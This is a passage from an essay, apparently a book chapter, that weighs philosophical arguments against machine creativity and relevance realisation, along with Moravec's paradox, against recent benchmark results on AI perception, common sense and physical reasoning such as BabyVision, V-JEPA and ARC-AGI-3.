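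Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what matters. They contrast a *small world*, such as chess, where every problem is well defined, with the *large world* that organisms live in, where nobody could list everything that might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn part of the large world into a small one. They call this step *relevance realization*. An algorithm that did this by searching for the relevant features would need limits on its search. Choosing those limits is another problem of relevance, which needs limits of its own, and so on forever. Since organisms do pick out what matters, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they do not do it purely by computation.

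This regress shows that no agent, whether a frog or a program, can base every judgement of relevance on an earlier one. The frog avoids the regress because it inherited eyes and a brain that respond to small, dark, moving things without a prior judgement that they are relevant. A trained network also responds to some features and not to others without searching through the alternatives. Jaeger and colleagues object that a programmer has to supply an algorithm's frame, even if only indirectly. But that is a difference in where the frame came from, and the network may still pick out the right things.

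They also allow that an algorithm could superficially mimic relevance realization. They claim only that it could never capture the whole process, because no limited being can define all of the world's meaning. But people are limited too, and a machine would not need a complete theory of relevance to cope about as well as they do.

### The uses of an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a related argument about tools. An *affordance* is an opportunity or obstacle in the surroundings of a creature with goals, such as a step it can climb or a locked door. People use screwdrivers to tighten screws, but also to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack (its cylinders hold bottles) or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could complete the list, and one use does not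 imply another, since a good paperweight may not have the hard corners needed to crack a coconut.

In outline, they argue as follows:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things.
2. No list made in advance can contain all the uses of an object, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only draw deductions from the categories it started with, or recombine them.
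4. So it cannot discover a use that was not already implicit in those categories.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot.

But a program does not need a list of uses. Nobody could list every English sentence either, yet a finite vocabulary and grammar allow endless new ones. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts links coconuts to engine blocks directly, and the program could use the same general rule to infer that the edge of a stone step would also work. A program that could simulate solid objects accurately would need even less, because it could drop a simulated coconut on each part of the block and see where it broke.

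Roli and colleagues would reply that the trick was implicit in what the program already knew, so it was not truly new. But the trick also follows from the block's shape and hardness and the laws of physics, and a person who thinks of it has still found a new use for the block. If "implicit" covers everything that follows from general knowledge about objects, the fourth step does not rule out a machine doing what that person did.

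Lego is a harder case. A program can combine standard bricks in endless ways, but once someone brings a cutter and sticky tape, pieces can take any shape and the program's list of parts is useless. A program that represented shapes and materials, instead of only whole bricks, could still cope. Neural networks can also form categories that nobody gave them. Roli and colleagues answer that designers still choose a network's inputs and its measure of success. But the inputs to an image network are only pixel brightnesses. With a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible pictures has about 2.4 million digits. Networks learn to detect cats even though "cat" is not one of the inputs. Human vision also starts from a fixed set of receptors in the eye.

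Roli and colleagues make a stronger case about trial and error. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. If this takes several steps and nothing indicates progress until the nut opens, random attempts would take too long. With 20 possible actions at each of six steps, there are 64 million sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about two years. However, a person who knew nothing about hard or brittle things would do no better. People solve the problem by using what they have learned from other objects, so the robot's chances depend on how well it can apply what it has learned elsewhere. This example is probably in LLMs' training data by now, so a fair test would need objects and goals that nobody had written about together.

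Roli and colleagues also conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable. Penrose, who says the same of mathematicians, at least proposed a physical process that might be responsible. Roli and colleagues rely on the impossibility of listing all of an object's uses, but this does not show that any particular behaviour of an organism is not computable.

### Robots that maintain themselves

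Roli and colleagues think algorithms cannot find affordances because algorithms do not want anything. In their view, organisms want things because they have to keep making themselves. A cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, which make its other activities possible, so no part could last without the rest. Biologists call this *organizational closure*. If this process stops, the cell dies, so whatever keeps it going is good for the cell. Jaeger (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that artificial "agents" will never be real ones.

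An ordinary robot does not meet this standard. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger maintains itself in a small way, but it cannot make a battery. A machine might meet the standard if it made all its own parts from raw materials, including its computer chips, and would fall apart if it stopped making them. Jaeger and colleagues say that nothing outside the living world has this organisation, but they define it by how processes depend on one another, not by a particular arrangement of materials. By their definition, such a machine could have goals of its own, though some people would then call it alive.

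Roli and colleagues would still exclude a machine that manufactured itself if a digital program controlled it, because they hold that any such program can only make deductions. This objection is separate from their objection that machines do not manufacture themselves, and it depends entirely on the argument about engine blocks. They do not rule out robots built from living cells.

They also claim that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so the history of its internal organisation contributes nothing. One reply, in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, is that an LLM's trained weights and the text it is working on are such a history. Dreyfus had already noted that a sophisticated network's output would depend on both the input and the network's state when the input arrives.

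It is also unclear why a machine would need wants of its own to work out how to do what someone has asked. A chess program beats its opponents without wanting to win. But a machine without wants might have no reason to prefer one project to another when nobody has given it a task.

### Failures that people could observe

Some of these critics made testable predictions about what computers would never do. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can set out as explicit instructions. Harry Collins, the first author of the gravitational-wave paper, also thought that computers would never drive, although the only tacit knowledge he considers irreducible is the collective kind, which people get from living in a society. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.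 Their defenders could say that these cars don't drive the way people do, but that would replace a prediction about what computers can do with a claim about how they do it.

Roli and colleagues predict that evolution inside a computer will never keep producing real novelty. They say such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity. In a simulation called Avida, small programs feed on virtual nutrients, reproduce and sometimes become parasites, but Roli and colleagues say the programs can use a new food source only because the designers made it edible. A simulation that kept growing more complex for as long as anyone ran it would be evidence against their prediction. But if they would dismiss every novelty in it as implicit in the rules, no result could count against the prediction.

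Denning's example of a virtuoso violinist involves both kinds of claim. He says that people cannot communicate her skill to a machine, which listeners could test by hearing a robot play behind a screen. He adds that a robot that imitated her would still not grasp how she feels when she plays, because it has no biological body, but no recital could test that. A machine's performance also could not test his claim that LLMs do not understand the words they use, or the view in the Communications of the ACM column that machines cannot care about anything. The column accepts that some LLMs can pass the Turing test. It also denies that LLMs can make commitments, since people blame the designers when an LLM causes damage. Whom people blame is partly a matter of law and custom, and they could decide not to hold a machine responsible even if it did everything it said it would do.

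Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that observers may be unable to distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They reply that their account explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves, which may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it. But an imitation that observers could not distinguish from true agency would have to be able to find new uses for engine blocks, which Roli and colleagues say no algorithm can do.

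## Whether basic skills lead quickly to creativity

Dreyfus thought that computers would struggle to think as people do because they lack the everyday skills of living creatures. Some roboticists agree that thought rests on these skills but are much more hopeful about machines. They regard perception and movement as the hard part of intelligence, and expect a machine that has mastered them to acquire the rest fairly soon. As an argument for creative machines, their view runs roughly as follows:

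1. Perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, whereas human abstract thought took a few million at most.
2. The longer an ability took to evolve, the harder it is to build.
3. So perception and movement are the hard part, and abstract thought is fairly easy to add to them.
4. Anything that can think abstractly can also be creative.
5. So machines that perceive and move as well as people will soon be as creative as people.
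6. Computers keep getting faster, and human brains do not.
7. So those machines will soon become more creative than any human.

### Brooks's timeline

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks based his argument for the first three steps on a timeline of life on Earth. He dated the first single-celled organisms to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. He put agriculture at 19,000 years ago and writing at less than 5,000. Some of these dates have changed (archaeologists now date the first farming to about 12,000 years ago), but the pattern is the same. If the history of life were compressed into one day, the first fish would appear at about 8:15 p.m., humans a minute before midnight, and writing in the last eighth of a second.

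Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He built his robots in the same order, starting with basic skills. The first, Allen, had a layer of control that kept it away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander at random, and a third made it head for distant places, while the lower layers kept working.

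Brooks also considered a rival reading of the dates, in which symbols were the key invention because change sped up once evolution had produced them. AI researchers could then start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots that tied perception closely to action. That is evidence about how to build a robot that can cross a room, but it doesn't show that such a robot will easily learn to reason.

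The fourth step needs separate support because creativity is not on Brooks's list of simple things. Almost all adults can see, walk and reason, but few write memorable music. A defender could cite Chalmers's point that the difference between Turing and an average person is modest, and argue that the step from ordinary thought to great originality is also small. That may be true of brains, but nobody knows how large the step would be for a machine.

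### Moravec's paradox and his forecasts

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had made a similar argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where he also stated the paradox now named after him. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it. Reasoning, he added, is a thin veneer that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

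Moravec expected robots to follow the same course as human ancestors. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that computers would become a thousand times more powerful within a decade, making reptile-like robots possible. In an essay for Edge in 2000, he described four generations of robots. The first would do simple chores with about 10 billion calculations a second, which he considered equal to a lizard's brainpower. The second would learn from experience, as mammals do. The third would rehearse its actions in a mental model of the world, like a small primate, and the fourth would reason about that model, like a person.

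In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what a good graphics card can now manage. Any recent phone far exceeds what he thought a lizard-level robot would need. Yet robots that can do most simple chores in an unfamiliar home have not become ordinary products, so hardware cannot have been the only obstacle. Moravec may have set the human figure too low, since Shulman and Bostrom's range goes up to 10²¹, but that would not explain the delay in lizard-level robots.

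### Cats before people

Yann LeCun is a prominent recent advocate of starting with animal abilities. In a 2023 post quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he said AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before that of humans. The podcast episode *EP20* (2025), from The Information Bottleneck, advertises his explanation of why a dog's intelligence, rather than a person's, is the hardest for AI to reach.

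LeCun thinks LLMs lack a *world model*, which would predict what will happen next from the present state of the world and an imagined action. A cat with such a model can judge whether it will reach a shelf before it jumps. He doubts that a system can learn one from text alone. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his calculation that all the text on the internet is about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through her eyes. For a child who is awake eleven hours a day, that is a little under two megabytes a second.

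The calculation shows that video is plentiful, but not that advanced thought requires it. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. He could still hear, touch and move, so LeCun could say that Saunderson learned a world model in those ways, but he would have learned it from far less data than a sighted child receives.

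LeCun accepts that basic skills come first but doesn't promise that everything else will quickly follow. He told James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* reports him saying in April 2026 that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Brooks has become even more cautious. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), he says his approach has led to more than 20 million robots in people's homes, but he suspects human-level AI will take hundreds of years.

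### What evolutionary time measures

The second step of the argument treats the time an ability took to evolve as a measure of its difficulty. By Brooks's dates, about 84 per cent of the history of life came before the first fish. Life was single-celled for most of that time, so if time measured difficulty, the chemistry of a cell would be much harder to build than an eye or a leg. This might be true, but then the billions of years on the timeline cannot all count towards perception and movement. Even so, the period since the first fish is 220 times as long as the period since the first humans.

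An ability may also have taken a long time to evolve because it was of little use. In 3.5 billion years, evolution has not produced an animal that quickly multiplies ten-digit numbers, yet a calculator does it easily. By contrast, the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated in 1994 that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, or less than half a million years for small animals that breed every year. Their estimate leaves out the parts of the brain that interpret what the eye sees. Evolution seems able to produce complicated things quickly when each small improvement helps an animal survive.

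A short evolutionary interval is more informative than a long one because it limits how many successive genetic changes could have occurred. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six million years ago, which is roughly 240,000 generations at 25 years each. The difference between human and ape thought therefore cannot have required a very long series of genetic changes, although it could have included one very lucky step, as Shulman and Bostrom's model allows. This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument. But evolution started from an ape's whole brain, with its memory, curiosity and social life. A robot that could see and climb as well as an ape might still lack something else that made the move from ape to human thought short.

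Other animals are a further problem. Hawks, cats and octopuses have excellent senses and control of their movements, and vertebrates have had such abilities for hundreds of millions of years. If reasoning is simple for any creature with these skills, it is surprising that only one lineage developed algebra. Defenders can reasonably answer that the others had no use for algebra, or that large brains need too much food. But then what evolves, and when, depends on what natural selection favours, so defenders can no longer assume that the late arrival of abstract thought, or the long history of perception, shows how hard either is to build.

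### Modern brains and the slow start of invention

The last entries on Brooks's timeline also have a different cause from the earlier ones. Farming, writing and expert knowledge spread because people taught them to one another, while human brains changed very little. A baby from 20,000 years ago would presumably learn to read if she grew up today. The speed of these developments shows how fast culture can change, but not that a single brain could easily have made them.

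Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that human ancestors were making clothes and campfires even before anatomically modern humans appeared, and that culture then hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress, so he argues that natural selection cannot have favoured human brains for their ability to innovate, and that it instead favoured people who could preserve what their elders knew. Deutsch thinks even this took creativity, because a child watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for, and correct the guess if it is wrong.

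This history counts against the fifth step. Prehistoric people could see, move and solve everyday problems about as well as anyone alive today, and by Deutsch's account they could also think creatively, but new ideas did not multiply quickly. Deutsch attributes this to relentless suppression of anything new, which he infers largely from the lack of progress itself. Another possible explanation is that small, scattered groups had few inventors and easily lost what they invented. Deutsch grants that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, and gives ancient Athens as a counterexample. On either account, people with modern brains needed something more before invention sped up, such as freedom to disagree or enough neighbours to learn from.

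Faster hardware alone would not make up for this. A community of machines that thought a thousand times faster than people would still need three centuries to get through 300,000 years of stasis. Machines can avoid the wait by starting with what people have already written, as LLMs do, but then their head start comes from those writings rather than from skill at seeing and moving.

Human thought must depend on something about human brains as well as on culture. In the 1960s psychologists raised a chimpanzee named Washoe among people and taught her more than a hundred signs, but neither she nor any other ape raised this way has gone on to anything like human invention.

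Experiments on machines could help distinguish between these explanations. If basic skills are the hard part, giving a system practice at seeing and handling objects should noticeably improve its reasoning and inventions compared with those of an otherwise identical system without the practice. If culture matters more, access to books and to other inventors should make a bigger difference. If the evolutionary dates mainly reflect what was useful to animals, they are a poor guide to what will help a machine.

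### The monkey and the moon

Even if human-like thought requires perception and movement, they may be only a small part of what a machine needs. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term *first-step fallacy* for the belief that any success in AI is a step on a continuous path to human intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) gives the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3, which people all greeted as steps towards general AI. She repeats Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

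The comparison is better than it first appears, because distant descendants of some tree-climbing monkeys did land on the moon. The grasping hands that primates evolved in trees were probably useful for building rockets, but nobody could have reached the moon by getting better at climbing. Similarly, a robot's skill with its hands might be necessary for some later achievement, but most of the work would remain.

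Mitchell's criticism mostly concerns programs that are good at one difficult task, and she accepts Moravec's explanation of why easy things are hard for machines. She thinks the obstacle researchers keep meeting is common sense, so it matters whether "basic skills" include it. If they do, a machine that has them can already deal with most of what happens to an ordinary adult, and it is more plausible that abstract thought will follow. If they include only perception and movement, the machine may still lack common sense, and that lack defeated the expert systems of the 1980s. LLMs have become much better at everyday questions since Mitchell wrote, without first learning to move, which suggests that at least some common sense can develop separately from movement.

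### Deutsch's missing idea

David Deutsch believes that the approach everyone is taking will not lead to creativity. He has no doubt that machines can be creative, given the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. But in an article for the Oxford Martin School (2012) he wrote that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence had made no progress in sixty years, because nobody understood how people create new explanations. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes his remark from 2011 that once this problem has been solved, programming such a machine "will not be difficult".

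Deutsch's main example is chess. A position has too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all, so every improvement since Turing's first design has come from narrowing the program's search further to lines that are likely to win. A person, by contrast, can decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or get bored and invent another game. Deutsch concludes that as chess programs improve, they move further from general intelligence, and that adding more skills of this kind will never produce it.

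In an online discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*, one commenter replied that creativity must be some kind of search, which learning from experience makes more efficient. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search in a broad sense, but says that people invent and revise their objectives as they go, so he rejects the method of training a program to meet a testable goal. However, natural selection also works by a single fixed criterion, the survival and reproduction of genes, and it produced people who give up having children to study mathematics. So a process with a fixed criterion can produce minds that choose their own goals, although this doesn't show that present methods of training will.

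Deutsch also argues that the missing idea may be simple. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information that gives humans this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks it plausible that researchers need only one more idea to succeed. This would support Brooks and Moravec if machines had everything an ape has, because only a small addition would remain.

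But a small amount of information can be very hard to find. A burglar who tried one combination a second would need more than 30,000 years to try every possible combination of a safe with a twelve-digit code. The genetic differences also work only together with the rest of an ape's genome. So the DNA argument is a reason to think that the addition is small, but it doesn't show how long people will take to discover it or whether it would work in a machine with a different design.

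It is unclear what would change Deutsch's mind. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test of general intelligence that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed for a future model. Deutsch argues that thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. A machine that proved a famous theorem on request would therefore not satisfy him. One that chose a neglected problem, explained why it mattered and persuaded experts to work on it would be harder for him to dismiss, though he could still ask how much of the choice came from its training.

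### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

Moravec's paradox may be less well established than its fame suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested it. A test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

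This selection can create the paradox even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, of which 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Across the full list, knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help predict whether it is hard for machines. But someone who looks only at the last two groups will find that every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

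Narayanan doesn't carry out the test either, and it would be difficult because there is no complete list of tasks to sample from. But he also gives a case in which the paradox was a bad guide. People used to cite computer vision as easy for humans and hard for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas behind them already existed when Moravec published his book.

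He suggests that the important difference is between closed tasks, such as chess, and open-ended ones, such as law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each, but nobody can give a program immediate and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. On this view, evolution has little to do with which abilities machines acquire first.

### Mathematics before housework

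AI has so far gained abilities in a different order from evolution. Computers played draughts and proved simple theorems decades before they could reliably recognise a cat. In 2026, AI systems were producing advanced mathematical proofs while LeCun was still pointing out that there were no domestic robots.

Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) foresaw that computers might soon meet most of people's needs for information while humans still did the construction, cleaning and repair. But his four generations of robots put human-like reasoning last, after the abilities of lizards, mammals and small primates. In the Edge essay, he compared reasoning programs to shallow puddles and wondered whether anyone could fill a pool from the surface down. In mathematics, at least, developers seem to have built programs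 that reason in considerable depth.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs its own basic skills before it can do advanced abstract work. A weaker form of the claim can survive, because LLMs learned from books and papers written by people with bodies, so their reasoning may depend indirectly on sensorimotor knowledge. Mathematics may also be a special case. A computer can check a formal proof at once, whereas a robot learning to wash dishes needs several seconds for each attempt and breaks some of them. Narayanan's distinction explains the order well, but it gives little reason to expect equally fast progress in fields where nobody can check the results quickly.

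The claim that basic skills quickly lead to creativity is still untested, because no machine yet has the full range of basic skills. Machines can evidently acquire abstract abilities before basic ones, which removes one reason for believing the claim. This order may also make the claim harder to test. The first robot that can run a household will probably contain a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, so if it also composes good music, that ability may come from the writing rather than from its basic skills. The evidence would be much better if a robot learned to see, move and solve practical problems without any human text, and then began to invent things nobody had shown it.

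## Experiments on perception, common sense and movement

Researchers have measured how well existing machines see, understand everyday objects and handle them. A machine that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the test may have prevented it from showing the ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates these possibilities with two terms from linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it does under particular conditions.

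### Failures that come from the test

Psychologists who study infants have long relied on this distinction. Babies drop their favourite toys and seem to disregard gravity. But when experimenters put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. They already expected unsupported things to fall, but were too clumsy to show it when they handled objects themselves.

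A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so in the 1970s researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, as others had done with Washoe. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language as well as the vocal tract for speech.

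Firestone applies this reasoning to neural networks that sort pictures into categories. Some of them confidently label a meaningless pattern of black and white bars "crossword puzzle". Such a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "a pattern of bars" is not on the list. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people choose from the same kind of list, with options like "bagel" and "starfish", people agreed with the network more often than chance. The strange label is therefore poor evidence that the network sees nothing like people do, although the experiment doesn't show that it sees as they do.

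Another failure cannot be explained in this way. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and two colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching or one was inside the other, but they did little better than guess whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, poor vision did not cause the failure, and even ducklings can learn a similar task. Firestone concludes that convolutional networks really lack the ability. His conclusion applies only to that design, and Kim's team suggested that a network might succeed if it first divided the picture into separate objects.

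Training can also cause errors. Most of these networks classify a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category, and they began to classify by shape. The networks had been able to use shape all along, but their earlier training had not required it.

### Abilities that children have early

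Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested *multimodal* models, LLMs that take in pictures as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos to test 12 abilities, ordered by when children acquire them, following the psychologist Jean Piaget. An early one is object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight. In one video that tests it, someone shuffles several cups, one of which has a ball under it, and the model has to say where the ball is. A late one is mechanical reasoning, such as working out how the parts of a device will move.

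The experiment covered 230 models, each with 11 styles of prompt, and 20 people recruited online also answered the questions. People averaged 87 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 75 per cent, but its results varied greatly from one ability to another:

| Ability, from earlier to later | People (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88 | 57 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 75 |
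| Taking another's visual perspective | 92 | 55 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 85 |
| Using tools | 92 | 98 |

o1 averaged 70 per cent on the five earliest abilities, compared with 84 for people, and 90 per cent on the three latest, compared with 87 for people. This fits Moravec's paradox. Li and colleagues say that models consistently do worse on the early abilities, but their figures contain exceptions. QVQ-72B, an open model trained to reason, averaged 70 per cent on the five earliest abilities and only 58 on the three latest. GPT-4o slightly outscored people at telling where one object ends and another begins, which is among the first things infants learn.

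Larger models did better on the late abilities, but size made less difference to the early ones. For each ability, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating scores to model size. On seven of the nine earlier abilities, scores rose significantly less with size than on the three in the last stage, and scores on perspective-taking fell as size increased. Models trained to reason step by step did no better than ordinary ones on most abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot acquire these abilities through scaling alone.

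That is a strong conclusion to base on models available at one time. The open models had between 1 and 110 billion weights, and they had mostly learned from similar material. The lack of improvement across that range suggests that adding weights helps little when models are built and trained in similar ways, but it doesn't show what a different approach would do. The test may also have underestimated the models. Accuracy rose by more than 6 per cent when a prompt included a short description of the concept behind the question, while most other changes of wording made no improvement. Such a reminder should help little if a system has no grasp of the concept.

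Li and colleagues also checked for the opposite problem, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Their method, *concept hacking*, keeps the wording of a question but alters the picture so that the correct answer is reversed. For instance, a bridge in a photograph may look narrower in the distance only because of perspective, and the altered picture could show a bridge that actually narrows. A model that understands perspective should get both right, whereas one that has learned to answer "the bridge is the same width throughout" will fail the second. People did about equally well on both versions. Almost no model did, and several, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but fell below chance on the altered ones. With only 45 pairs, a single model's score is imprecise, but the method is good because memorised answers make a model do worse on the altered pictures.

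### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test from January 2026, relies even less on language. The researchers started with textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and collected 388 questions that involve following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or spotting the figure that differs from the rest. They threw out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer.

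Adults scored 94.1 per cent. The best of 11 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7, well behind the six-year-olds in a small pilot study. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports much lower scores for other leading models, including 34.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. When counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, no model got more than 20.5 per cent right, while people made no mistakes. Models also still had trouble with sameness. On questions about finding matching figures, adults scored 80 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro about 15.

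Chen and colleagues suspected that the models did badly partly because they had to answer in words. A child can show which string belongs to which balloon by tracing it with a finger, but would find it much harder to describe the route. They therefore adapted 280 of the questions for programs that generate images, which could answer by drawing on the picture. These programs showed promising gains at following lines and spotting small differences, but were still unreliable. Some of the models' failures may therefore have been failures of performance, although a program that draws is a different system from one that answers in words, and its success cannot prove that the other has the same underlying ability.

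By July 2026 most of the gap had closed. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI published BabyVision scores of 90.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for its own model, Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Some of the people who built BabyVision work at Moonshot, but the company reported higher scores for two competitors than for its own model. The best model got about one question in ten wrong, compared with one in two in January and one in seventeen for adults.

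The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the models in July could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge a corner of a picture or compare two figures pixel by pixel. Kimi gives scores without Python for some other visual tests, but not for BabyVision. Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23 to 46 per cent on the very difficult ZeroBench, but by less than four points on a test of mathematics with diagrams. Python could therefore account for much or little of the improvement on BabyVision.

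Whether this matters depends on the standard. A model that compares two figures by running a program can find the odd one out, and people also use tools when a picture is too small to make out. But the model has matched only the child's output, because it doesn't see the difference at a glance as the child does. Kimi also reports results on its own private test, meant to measure the simplest parts of visual perception, on which no model reached 60 per cent. It gives no human score for that test, so the results don't show how far the models are behind people.

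The models' low scores on BabyVision in January reflected an empirical gap and were not evidence of a barrier. It was natural then to say that the models lacked basic components of vision, but if they did, developers supplied those components or found a way around them within half a year. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting similar results.

### Learning physics from video

Some researchers think that children are born with knowledge of objects, which would explain why models that learn everything from data have trouble acquiring it. A 2025 experiment at Meta counts against the idea that such knowledge has to be built in. Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network called V-JEPA on ordinary videos with parts hidden. The network had to predict an abstract description of the missing parts rather than every pixel, and it learned for itself how to form these descriptions.

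They then tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test babies. They showed it pairs of short films, one possible and one impossible, and used its prediction errors as a measure of surprise. In the impossible film, an object might vanish while it was behind a screen. A network that had learned nothing about objects would make larger errors on the impossible film only half the time. On a test called IntPhys, V-JEPA did so in 98 per cent of pairs. Multimodal LLMs and networks that predicted pixels scored close to chance. Scale mattered less than one might expect, because even a version trained on a single week of video did better than chance.

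This fits LeCun's view that a machine needs to predict the world at the right level of abstraction. But V-JEPA scored below 70 per cent on two other tests of the same kind. In 2025, Florian Bordes, Garrido and others released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more varied and realistic scenes. People were almost always right on it, while most models performed at about chance level. What V-JEPA learned about objects carried over to films unlike its training videos, but not to every kind of scene. A baby's early knowledge has limits too, so the fair comparison would be with infants of various ages watching the same films.

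### Words for sights and movements

Language contains a good deal of information about what things look and feel like. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues measured how much of it LLMs pick up. They had LLMs rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly they experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands or feet when dealing with it.

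The models' ratings matched people's most closely on qualities that do not depend on the senses, less closely on sensory qualities, and least closely on movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual qualities, as one would expect if the gap came from missing data. The comparison is imperfect, because models trained with and without images may differ in other ways, such as size.

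If the explanation is right, recordings of touch and movement should reduce the remaining differences, though the study did not test this. The study also measured only how models describe movement, and a model could rate "juggling" exactly as people do and still be unable to juggle.

### Games without instructions

Common sense includes working out what is going on in an unfamiliar situation. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to try moves to see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all the games.

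The score reflects efficiency as well as success. At the launch, ARC Prize divided the number of actions a person needed on a level by the number the model needed, and squared the result. A model that finished a level but took ten times as many actions as a person therefore earned 1 per cent for it, so a model can make some progress on this test and still score very low.

The best score in March was about 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September. ARC Prize also recorded 99.9 per cent for Astra that day, and OpenAI gives this higher figure in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

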